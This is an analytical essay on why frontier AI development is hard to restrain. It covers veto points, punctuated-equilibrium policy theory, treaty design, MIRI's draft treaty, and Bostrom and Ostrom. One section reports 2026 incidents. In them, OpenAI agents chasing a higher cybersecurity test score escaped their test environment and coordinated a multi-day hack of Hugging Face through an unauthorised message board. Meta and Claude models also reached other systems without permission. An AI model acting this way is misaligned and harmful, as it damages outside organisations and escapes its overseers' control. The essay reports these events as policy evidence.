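Investors have even less control over the largest companies. Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI work with advertising revenue, and their founders hold enough shares with extra votes to outvote everyone else. Mark Zuckerberg can keep building AI at Meta even if most other shareholders object.

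Employees are harder to replace, and they don't need anyone's permission to leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it, more than 700 of the company's about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days. The staff could effectively veto the decision because the company would have had almost nobody left without them, but they used this power against the one body that could overrule OpenAI's management. Many also owned shares that would have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed.

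Employees have sometimes stopped their company from doing work they thought was wrong. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire, but other companies took over the work. If employees at one frontier laboratory walked out over safety, rivals could likewise continue the work, with or without hiring the people who left.

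To slow frontier AI, employees at several companies would need to refuse to work on it at the same time. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, shows that many of them talk with staff at other companies, but signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. Employers could probably replace most of the 4 percent or so of staff who signed early on, though losing a few key researchers might hurt disproportionately. As AI does more of the coding and research, staff will have less power to stop development by leaving.

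### Leaders, followers and people who modify models

Premise 1 holds at present for a leading American developer because the many companies and several governments it depends on cooperate, either to profit or to keep the United States ahead. US export controls apply to chips that go abroad or to foreign users, not to an ordinary sale from Nvidia to a laboratory in Texas. Stopping such a sale would probably need a new law or an unusual use of emergency powers. The Dutch or Taiwanese government could block supplies more directly, but would risk a serious conflict with the United States. If these governments came to want a slowdown, an international agreement could restrict the same supplies.

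Whether a follower needs other actors' consent depends on where it is based. Amazon, which designs its own chips, faces much the same conditions as the leading American laboratories. Moonshot, a Chinese company, faces different conditions because one foreign government can unilaterally cut off most of the best chips it uses. Premise 1 is therefore false for a Chinese company that wants to match the largest American training runs. It remains roughly true for one willing to stay some months behind, since that company can use Chinese chips, and more efficient training methods reduce the number it needs.

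Someone who modifies a published model needs the least consent. Even an adjustment that took 1 percent of 10^26 operations would occupy 1,000 H100s for only about a month at 40 percent of their top speed. At $3 an hour per H100, that would cost about $2 million, and many adjustments need far less. The original developer consented when it published the weights, and it has no practical way to take them back. A small rental is also unlikely to count as the "significant" computing power that the November rule restricts.

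These modified models will rarely advance the frontier, because they start from models that are already behind it. They can still be dangerous if somebody removes their safeguards. Export controls and a town's refusal of a data centre do little to prevent this, because the work can run on chips that thousands of companies and universities already have.

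## Crises and sudden policy change

As of early December 2026, no act of Congress or treaty limited frontier AI development. But governments with many veto points do sometimes change policy, and the change can be large. Between 1939 and 1950, Presidents Roosevelt and Truman repeatedly asked Congress to expand Social Security, the American public pension. Members introduced 54 bills on it in 1941 alone, but Congress made only two very minor changes over the whole period. Then in August 1950, Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77 percent and covered far more people. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003) use this case in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* to argue that "gridlock" is an incomplete description of American policymaking.

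### Why blocked systems change in jumps

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called this pattern, in which policy barely changes for long periods and then changes abruptly, punctuated equilibrium in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They attribute it to limited attention. Congress can't consider every subject at once, so it leaves most of them to a few committees, an agency and the industry concerned, who usually see the subject similarly. This arrangement breaks down when outsiders come to see the subject differently and find someone else with the power to act on it. In the 1950s most Americans saw nuclear power as progress, and its supporters ran nuclear policy. When people came to see it as dangerous, opponents took their case to courts, state regulators and other congressional committees. Dispersed authority therefore gives newcomers more places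 to seek change, as it did for supporters of state AI laws.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why big policy changes are rare. People have to recognise a problem, somebody has to have a workable proposal, and the political mood has to favour action. These conditions develop largely separately. When they come together, a "policy window" opens, but usually too briefly for anyone to write a good proposal, so people who already have one have an advantage.

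A disaster can open a window for policy change. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, concentrates the harm on a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. This timing gives officials and companies little chance to agree on a reassuring explanation before everyone else hears the news.

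Jones and colleagues compare the cost of reaching a decision to friction between tectonic plates, which hold still while pressure builds and then slip. Without that cost, a government's response would be R = βS, where S is the strength of the outside signal and β is the benefit of acting on it. If reaching agreement costs C, the response is βS − C, and the government does nothing until βS exceeds C.

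Suppose the pressure for stricter AI rules grows by one point a year. A government that faces no obstacles to acting tightens its rules by one point every year. A government that acts only when the pressure reaches ten points does nothing for nine years and then tightens its rules by ten points. Both have the same rules after ten years, but the second government's rules were too weak for most of that time. With a fast-moving technology, this delay could matter more than the size of the eventual change.

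### Measuring the jumps

Jones and colleagues tested the theory on 15 American datasets containing 305,486 observations in total. For most of the policy data, they calculated the year-to-year change in each category, such as spending on one programme or the number of laws on one topic.

They then measured kurtosis, which is high when a series combines many tiny changes with a few very large ones. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution. Suppose one budget alternately rises and falls by 2 percent for 50 years. Another stays the same in 48 of those years, rises by 10 percent once and falls by 10 percent once. The variance is 4 in both cases, but the kurtosis is 1 for the first budget and 25 for the second.

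| What changes | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Budget authority (what Congress allows agencies to commit) | 85.3 |
| Budget outlays (what the government spends) | 59.6 |
| House hearings | 29.3 |
| Senate hearings | 28.4 |
| Statutes | 23.8 |
| Stories in *Congressional Quarterly* | 23.5 |
| Stories in the *New York Times* | 10.2 |
| Executive orders | 9.8 |
| Share prices | 7.6 |
| Presidential elections | 5.9 |
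| Senate elections | 4.5 |
| House elections | 3.7 |

As the theory predicts, the average is lowest, at 6.4, for newspaper stories, elections and share prices, which involve little bargaining. It rises to 22.8 for hearings, specialist coverage, executive orders and statutes, and to 72.4 for budgets.

The order within these groups fits the prediction less well. Statutes score lower than hearings, even though hearings are much easier to arrange. Because kurtosis is also very sensitive to a few extreme values, the researchers left out changes of more than 1,000 percent and, as a second method, fitted a curve to the larger increases. A gentler slope means more big jumps. The slope was 0.448 for statutes, 0.507 for executive orders, 0.575 for House hearings, 0.647 for Senate hearings and 0.885 for newspaper stories, so by this measure statutes had the most big jumps, as predicted.

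The second method also weakens the claim that friction makes the quiet periods longer. Everything except budgets fitted an exponential curve, and within that family of curves, more big jumps mean less stability. For legislation, the evidence that friction makes jumps larger is therefore better than the evidence that it makes calm periods longer. Some of the jumps could also come from legislators copying each other, and Jones and colleagues accept that their method can't separate this from friction. Counting laws shows how abruptly Congress turns to a subject, but not whether it made the rules stricter.

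Studies of other countries have found the same pattern. Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) compared institutions within the United States, Belgium and Denmark. This design is useful because institutions in the same country face the same events. In each country, kurtosis was higher in institutions where decisions were harder to reach. Another 2009 study, of budgets in several Western democracies, found many small changes and a few very large ones under both presidential and parliamentary governments.

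Workman and Thomas (2024) note that researchers have also found the pattern in authoritarian countries. Vetoes alone do not easily explain this, since an autocrat needs fewer people's consent. Autocrats may react late because they hear less bad news. Workman and Thomas also describe a debate over L-kurtosis, a measure that many researchers now prefer because extreme values distort it less. Critics question whether it captures what the theory means by a punctuation.

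Pooling budget categories that vary by different amounts can also raise kurtosis. If changes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 percent in half the categories and 5 percent in the other half, the pooled changes have a kurtosis of about 5.6, even though no category ever makes an unusual jump. High kurtosis alone therefore can't prove that a quiet policy area is building up to a big change.

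Premise 4 still holds if friction makes policy changes larger, because the premise is about how likely a change is, not how large it is. But a long deadlock over AI is weaker evidence about the future than it seems, since the change that finally passes may be much larger than anything legislators could have agreed on before.

### From Mythos to the White House Accord

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, an unreleased model, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios, this jolted the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. Anthropic let only a small group of partners, including technology companies and banks, use the model. Fortune (2026) reports that it added another 150 organisations on 2 June. The same day, Trump signed the executive order that invites developers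 to show the government new models before a wider release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the breach that led it to pause training. Its AI agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, and the victims included Hugging Face and Modal Labs. OpenAI was testing two models at the time, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes how the agents used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face that lasted several days.

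Employees of several laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier* later in July, and Amodei published his first essay on slowing down on 12 September. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that, according to Amodei, the Hugging Face hack and the prospect of AI that improves itself had made the case for slowing down convincing. Amodei's American rivals supported the call, but a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry called it fearmongering.

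On 29 September, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems
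- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems

The Accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

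### Attention, promises and law

The events of 2026 changed what people focused on. Before then, senior people in the industry had rarely called for a slowdown in public, but by September the heads of four rival companies were doing so. Altman described the July hack as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

Neither disclosure fully fits Birkland's definition. Mythos revealed a possible harm but didn't hurt any particular town or group. The hack had identifiable victims, though few people would have known them. In both cases, the developer announced the news itself and could prepare its explanation first. Most AI incidents probably start inside a company, so laws that require prompt incident reports may help later incidents draw more attention.

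Companies also made new promises. After Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and the Accord extended a weaker form of outside evaluation to all six signatories. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI or requires it to stop training if an auditor finds a serious fault.

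Cooperation also declined in one case. White reports that Anthropic decided not to submit its Mythos 5.1 model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing. Anthropic had just asked for outside oversight, but it was still free to choose which outsiders to admit.

Binding law changed least. The June order left developers free to decline the reviews, and the details were secret. In September, advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework for the reviews, in a letter released by ARI (2026). In the Senate, Ted Cruz blocked Warner's AI risk management bill on the day the companies signed the Accord. Illinois did adopt its audit law in July, but a federal draft published on 4 June already referred to it, so the OpenAI incident can't have prompted the law.

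This pattern fits the theory of friction. Companies can make promises without a vote, and the president can sign an order alone. The June order came eight weeks after the Mythos disclosure, and the Accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Legislation needs many more people to agree, and none had followed.

### Whether a crisis would bring restraint

People who hope a crisis will bring restraint have good precedents. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s, partly over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws, a question it now debates about AI. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Seventeen months later the Oil Pollution Act became law, with no votes against the final version. It left the state laws in place and required shipowners to phase out most single-hulled tankers.

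Having a proposal ready before a crisis helps. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent almost three years on a bill meant mainly to lower drug prices, and it was close to failing when the American public learned of the thalidomide scandal in the summer of 1962. The drug had caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. By October Congress had unanimously passed a version of the bill that required companies to prove a drug was effective before selling it. American safety rules had already kept thalidomide off general sale, so the effectiveness requirement came more from the available bill than from the disaster. After an AI disaster, Congress might likewise pass whichever draft was available, including one written by an AI developer.

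Even a shocking event may not produce enough votes to change policy. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later, a proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers won 54 votes in the Senate and failed, because it needed 60.

A crisis can also make a government speed up. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, the United States created NASA and a military research agency and spent more on science and missiles. If Americans came to see an AI disaster as a sign that a rival was ahead, they might well respond the same way. The 2026 response was already partly like this. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms of the Accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The director of national intelligence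 chairs the task force, and its stated purpose was to keep America ahead in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). One of its vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, who had urged suspicion of the companies' request for an antitrust exemption.

China's reaction was also mixed. The foreign ministry dismissed the calls for a slowdown, but Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party and affect military competition. This shared fear of AI might support an agreement, but a security ministry could also use it to argue for a stronger military programme.

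Research on sudden policy changes is only slightly more encouraging. Jones and colleagues found that governments enter new areas in large jumps and withdraw from them more gradually. A licensing system might therefore last if it were the first big federal response to AI. But a large national programme to build AI would also be a new area of government activity, so it might last too.

### Fading attention and irreversible harm

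The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public alarm about a problem tends to fade once people realise how much a solution would cost. Suppose that each AI incident adds six points of pressure for new rules, and that legislators stay deadlocked until the total reaches ten. If half the pressure remains when the next incident happens, the total rises from 6 to 9 and then to 10.5, so legislators act after the third incident. If only a quarter remains, the total stays below 8 however many incidents there are, and the deadlock continues.

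A series of minor incidents could convince legislators that the danger is real, but incidents may also get less attention as they become common and seem normal. After OpenAI's disclosure, Meta reported that one of its models had reached beyond its test environment, and Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Officials also have reasons to calm people down. At the December meeting, the task force and companies repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries in cryptography are not "an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

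Waiting for a crisis only works if people can still respond afterward. Suppose it takes three serious incidents to produce a law, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of doing irreversible damage. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, so waiting would fail that often even if legislators always acted after the third incident. Waiting for evidence is much more reasonable for people who think AI has almost no chance of doing such damage.

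Irreversible damage need not be a disaster, since no later law could recall a dangerous model whose weights had spread while Congress was deadlocked.

### How to tell whether the deadlock has broken

Punctuated equilibrium can't show whether 2026 was a turning point, because it predicts both long calm and sudden change but not when either will come. Anyone could interpret another quiet year as a sign that pressure is building, so it is better to decide in advance what would count as evidence.

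The best evidence would be a federal law that lets officials delay the training or release of a frontier model, passed with the support of people who opposed such a power before April. If nearly all the votes for it came from Democrats newly elected in the midterms and members who already wanted such a law, the change of membership would explain most of the result, though the incidents may have influenced voters. If Cruz dropped his objections, or Trump signed a bill with mandatory limits, a change of mind after the incidents would be a more likely explanation. The evidence would be stronger if they cited the incidents and the law dealt with something the incidents had exposed, such as how companies contain agents during tests.

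The Accord's deadlines will provide some evidence sooner, but hiring an auditor is cheap for companies of this size. The evidence would be much stronger if an auditor found a serious fault and the company held back a valuable model until it had fixed the problem. Outsiders could confirm this only if the company or the auditor published the findings.

New rules would also have to last through a period without incidents. If companies were still delaying models to comply with them a year after the last frightening headline, the events of 2026 would have changed how companies act as well as what people discuss.

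## Whether fewer decision-makers would mean more restraint

Two premises of the argument depend on a comparison with a world that has fewer decision-makers. Premise 3 is that binding nearly all capable developers requires the consent of many independent authorities. This would be false if the consent of two or three governments were enough. Premise 6 is that a concentrated authority would use its power to restrain AI development.

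### The smallest group that gains

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling defined k as the size of the smallest group whose members do better by cooperating than they would if nobody cooperated, even when nobody outside the group joins in.

Suppose ten countries can each restrain their AI developers. Each country that does so loses 3.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If three countries restrain their developers, each of the three is 0.5 worse off than if none did. If four do, each of the four is 0.5 better off, so k, the smallest number of countries that gain by restraining together, is 4. The other six do much better, because each gains 4 and loses nothing.

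A group of four would be stable. If one country left, the other three would lose by continuing, so they would stop too, and the country that left would fall from 0.5 to 0. A group of five would be unstable because each member would get 1.5 by staying but 4 by leaving, since the other four would still gain by continuing. Six countries would therefore stay outside, although each country would get 6.5 if all ten joined. In 1994, the economist Scott Barrett found a similar pattern in a more general model, in which self-enforcing agreements tend to attract few members when the gains from full cooperation would be largest.

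Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) examines two devices that help. One is a minimum participation rule, under which a treaty binds nobody until enough countries have ratified it. With a minimum of four, the first three countries can sign without risking a loss of 0.5. With a minimum of ten, everyone would lose a gain of 6.5 if any country refused. But a country considering refusal might not believe that the other nine would drop the treaty, because they could still get 5.5 each by going ahead without it. If they really would drop it, each of the ten would have a veto.

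The other device is a trade restriction. Suppose each member's restrictions lower every outsider's payoff by 1, and ignore any loss to the members. An outsider then gains nothing from other countries' restraint, because the restrictions cancel the benefit. Once three countries have joined, a fourth gets 0.5 by joining and 0 by staying out, and the advantage of joining grows with each new member. All ten countries end up joining, without all ten having to agree at the start.

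### A treaty that waits for 44 states and one that needed 11

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It takes effect only when it has been ratified by 44 named states that had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. Russia, China and Britain wanted this rule so that the treaty couldn't take effect without India, Israel and Pakistan. India objected to making the treaty depend on its ratification and has never signed. The United States signed, but in 1999 the Senate voted 51–48 against ratification, which needed a two-thirds majority. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are now missing, so the treaty is not in force even though more than 170 states have ratified it.

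Nearly all testing stopped anyway. In the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested weapons in May 1998, North Korea was the only country known to have set off a nuclear explosion. The treaty's preparatory organisation already runs some 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean tests. But its inspectors have no right to visit a suspicious site until the treaty is in force.

The test ban shows that countries can restrain themselves even when a treaty has not taken effect, though the countries that mattered most gave up fairly little by stopping. The United States had already carried out more than a thousand tests and could use the results in computer simulations, whereas an AI company that stops training gives up its next product.

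The Montreal Protocol of 1987 needed only 11 ratifications to take effect, as long as those countries accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it restricted. A country could therefore block the treaty alone only if it accounted for more than a third of that consumption. The protocol took effect in January 1989, less than 16 months after negotiators adopted it. Members then had a year to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, and later stopped importing products containing them, such as refrigerators.

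Trade restrictions were one reason countries joined the Montreal Protocol, but developing countries also had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay their costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

### Which states an AI limit would need

In AI, the number of countries that agree to pause matters less than which ones they are, because the pause delays the frontier only until the most advanced outsider catches up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, estimated in November 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused. If China paused too, the next closest actor would probably need a couple of years. China's participation would therefore make the delay about four times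 as long, but adding 30 more countries would not extend it further unless they included the next most capable one.

The two-year estimate may be too high now, since a developer elsewhere could start from Chinese companies' open-weight models. But it still suggests that premise 3 is wrong about delays of around a year, which might need only two governments to agree.

An AI treaty would have to name both the United States and China as countries that must ratify it before it takes effect, as the nuclear test-ban treaty does with 44 countries. A rule based on countries' combined share, like the Montreal Protocol's, would not work well because the United States has roughly seven to nine times as much AI computing power as China. If the treaty took effect once countries with two-thirds of the world's AI chips had ratified it, it could easily start without China.

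A treaty that needs fewer ratifications can still be less likely to take effect. If 44 states decide independently and each is 98 percent likely to ratify, the chance that all of them do is about 41 percent, compared with 25 percent for two states that are each 50 percent likely to ratify. Domestic institutions can also block each government from ratifying. An American treaty still needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, although presidents often avoid this by making executive agreements, which a later president can drop more easily.

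MIRI's draft treaty deliberately keeps the number of vetoes low. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, that would govern by consensus. Other countries could join the treaty without getting a seat. A technical body would update the limits on training as methods improved, unless the council vetoed a change. In an emergency, the technical body's director could tighten key limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

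A disagreement between the two governments would therefore have different effects in different parts of the treaty. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so a deadlock would stop development. If a limit had been tightened in an emergency, a deadlock would restore the weaker limit. The drafters could prevent this by letting the stricter limit stand until the council agreed to lift it, but either country could then hold the other to a limit that had turned out to be unnecessary.

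The draft also has ways to restrain countries that never consent. Members could deny them chips and chipmaking equipment, impose sanctions and visa bans, or, as a last resort, carry out targeted cyber or military attacks on a project to build superintelligence. The trade measures would need help from the few countries that make advanced chips, so perhaps half a dozen governments would have to cooperate, still far fewer than 44. A military attack could start a war and would hardly be usable against a nuclear-armed country.

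Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai doubt that any agreement could cover enough developers. Their paper, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), agrees that a pause would need both the United States and China. But it argues that AI is much more decentralised than nuclear technology, with thousands of start-ups, academic laboratories and open-source groups advancing it. Most of these groups currently lack the chips to train a frontier model. The objection becomes stronger as training gets cheaper, so premise 3 may become truer during a long pause. The paper also points out that eight technology companies agreed in May 2026 to put advanced AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, which would make it harder for foreign inspectors to see what the companies were doing.

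If outsiders did catch up, the members might leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers a treaty without an exit clause. Under international law, a country can still leave such a treaty after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. One likely example is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

### What governments agreed in late 2026

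After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that it involves no commitment to slow down.

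Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). He added that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

These steps resemble the early stages of the path MIRI proposes, which starts with promises about misuse and secure channels between officials. The two sides would then warn each other of major training runs, and after that negotiate limits that each could verify. The talks so far suggest that dispersed authority isn't the only obstacle. Two leaders could agree on an incident channel without asking a legislature or a third country. They could have announced a joint intention to slow down the same way but didn't, so the more immediate obstacle seems to be that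 at least one of them doesn't want to.

Britain is trying to involve more countries. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails, none of which limits the pace of development: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

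The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It normally works by consensus, and its declarations aren't legally binding. A compact that needs everyone's approval will probably include only what its least enthusiastic member accepts. It could still be useful if it led to common tests and incident reports, which a later, smaller agreement could use.

### Bostrom's case for stronger central authority

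In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped to name the unilateralist's curse, made the best-known argument for concentrating authority. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Nearly all the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, if physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials, cities might not have survived long after people found out.

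Such an invention would be so dangerous because the world is in what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. States also have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with each other when they think their vital security is at stake. And people's motives vary widely, so many will act in their own interest even when it harms others, and a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. The hypothesis is that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world had left this condition. Bostrom doesn't claim to have proved it, only that nobody should be confident it is false.

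Bostrom doubts that people could halt technology altogether or change everyone's motives enough. That leaves much stronger policing, to stop individuals, and effective global governance, to stop states from racing. He illustrates the policing with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI systems alert officers to suspicious behaviour. Frontier AI is now mainly a global governance problem because few organisations can build it. If training became cheap enough for small groups, frontier AI would become a policing problem too.

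The economist Bryan Caplan described the most serious danger of such a remedy in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Past tyrannies had rival states, which gave their subjects somewhere to flee and an example of something better. Without rivals, a worldwide tyranny might never end. Bostrom accepts that surveillance and global governance could lead to a lasting despotism, and presents them as a trade-off. MIRI's draft treaty would need far less surveillance, but its drafters also admit that governments could abuse it. They reply that the alternative is worse, because without a treaty perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. This risk is a good reason to fear the present course, but it doesn't show that a global authority would stay within its limits.

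A world authority could also build a catastrophic AI system itself. It might think that only a superintelligent system could keep it in power, or it might misjudge the danger, and nobody outside it could stop it.

Somebody would also have to create the authority. If today's states created it by agreement, they would face the same vetoes a pause faces now, with more at stake. If one state imposed it on the others, it would probably need overwhelming power first, and it might try to get that power through advanced AI.

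Premise 6 has some merit. A world authority would have no rivals, so it would lose the main reason that companies and governments give for not slowing down. It would also avoid some of the errors behind the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each decision-maker has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a step safe. A single authority would then have a 10 percent chance of wrongly proceeding. If five developers each decide alone, the chance that at least one proceeds is 41 percent, but if they obey a majority vote, the chance that they proceed is under 1 percent. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having a decision that binds everyone, and that decision is best made by several independent judges.

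### How China has used its authority

China's leaders can change AI policy without winning a contested vote. The country's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. Seven agencies issued the final version in July, and it took effect in August, about four months after the draft. The EU's AI Act took 39 months, although it covers much more.

The Chinese rules are strict about what AI may say. Public AI services that could influence opinion must register and undergo a security assessment, and their models must uphold "core socialist values". But regulators relaxed the rules between the April draft, which would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate, and the July version, which asked them to take effective measures to improve its accuracy. The July version also added the exemption for models that companies don't offer to the public,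 so the rules do little to restrain frontier development.

China's government has also pushed hard for faster development. In 2017 it set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. China is less centralised than it may look from outside, but provincial and city officials compete to carry out the national goal fastest, using subsidies and cheap computing power to attract AI companies.

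China's record supports veto player theory's prediction that a concentrated authority can move more easily in either direction. The Chinese government has used this freedom to control models' output while speeding up AI development. That counts against premise 6 for national governments. It is weaker evidence about a world authority, because China's leaders have a rival and much of their policy responds to it. Those leaders could also reverse course if they came to see AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, and they could stop Chinese developers much faster than Congress could stop American ones.

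American presidents have some of the same freedom when they can act without Congress. Trump has used it to restrict chip exports to China, but at home he has mostly asked companies for promises, such as those in the White House Accord.

### Ostrom's defence of many centres

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, showed that people often manage shared resources well without a central authority. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes a fishery at Alanya, Turkey, where fishers draw lots for the best spots each September and then move one spot along every day so that everyone gets a turn. They can see when someone cheats, and they mostly enforce the system themselves.

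Ostrom applied this work to climate change in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009). She argued that waiting for a single global agreement was risky, because it might come late or fail. Cities, companies and countries could start without one, and many had their own reasons to, since burning less coal cleans a city's air and insulating a house lowers its heating bill. With many centres acting separately, people could compare what worked and build the trust that a wider agreement would need. She also listed drawbacks, including free-riding, inconsistent policies, and "leakage", where polluting activity moves to places with weaker rules.

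This defence works well for some AI policies. California passed its safety law without waiting for Congress, and Illinois went further by requiring audits. A state that makes chatbots safer for children benefits at once, whatever its neighbours do. Similarly, when accident risks add up across laboratories, a laboratory that reduces its own risk lowers the total, whatever the others do.

Shared rules like those among the fishers at Alanya work less well for a pause. A fisher who breaks the rules takes a few fish, while one AI developer that ignores a pause can advance the frontier for the whole world. A country that pauses alone also gets little local benefit comparable to the cleaner air it would get from cutting pollution. Legislators have still tried to act alone. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain to ban superintelligence.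 A British ban might set an example, but it wouldn't slow American or Chinese companies working in their own countries.

Ostrom's approach would at least help countries prepare for a pause, since any of them can train inspectors or develop ways to monitor chips before the others agree to use them. Britain is only partly following this approach. Its AI Security Institute already tests models and is offering its expertise to other countries, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Parliament could pass such a law without other governments.

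### How the default changes the comparison

Whether dispersed authority makes restraint less likely depends on whether AI development continues or stops by default. Suppose either five authorities or one must decide whether development may proceed. The five decide independently and can change the default only if they all agree. The table shows the chance that development stops, first if each authority is 80 percent likely to want it to stop, and then if each is 20 percent likely to.

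| | Permissive default (development continues unless stopped) | Approval default (development waits for permission) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersed authority (five must agree) | 33 percent; 0.03 percent | 99.97 percent; 67 percent |
| Concentrated authority (one decides) | 80 percent; 20 percent | 80 percent; 20 percent |

In most of the world, frontier training involves many decision-makers and is allowed by default. The European halt in approvals of genetically modified crops came close to a case with many decision-makers where approval was required first. China has few decision-makers. It allows models that companies keep to themselves by default, but its rule for public chatbots is closer to requiring approval.

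Five authorities are less likely than one to stop development under the permissive default, however worried they are, but more likely to stop it under the approval default, even if most of them want it to go ahead. In the bottom row, the single authority always makes a decision. If it made one only half the time, and was 80 percent likely to want development to stop, the chance of stopping would be 40 percent under the permissive default and 90 percent under the approval default.

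People who want restraint but fear a world government might therefore prefer to keep authority dispersed and make restriction the default. If five authorities start with a permissive default, all of them would have to agree to change it, and in the example where they are more worried, they would do so only a third of the time. But they would have to agree only once, and after that any one of them could keep the restriction in place.
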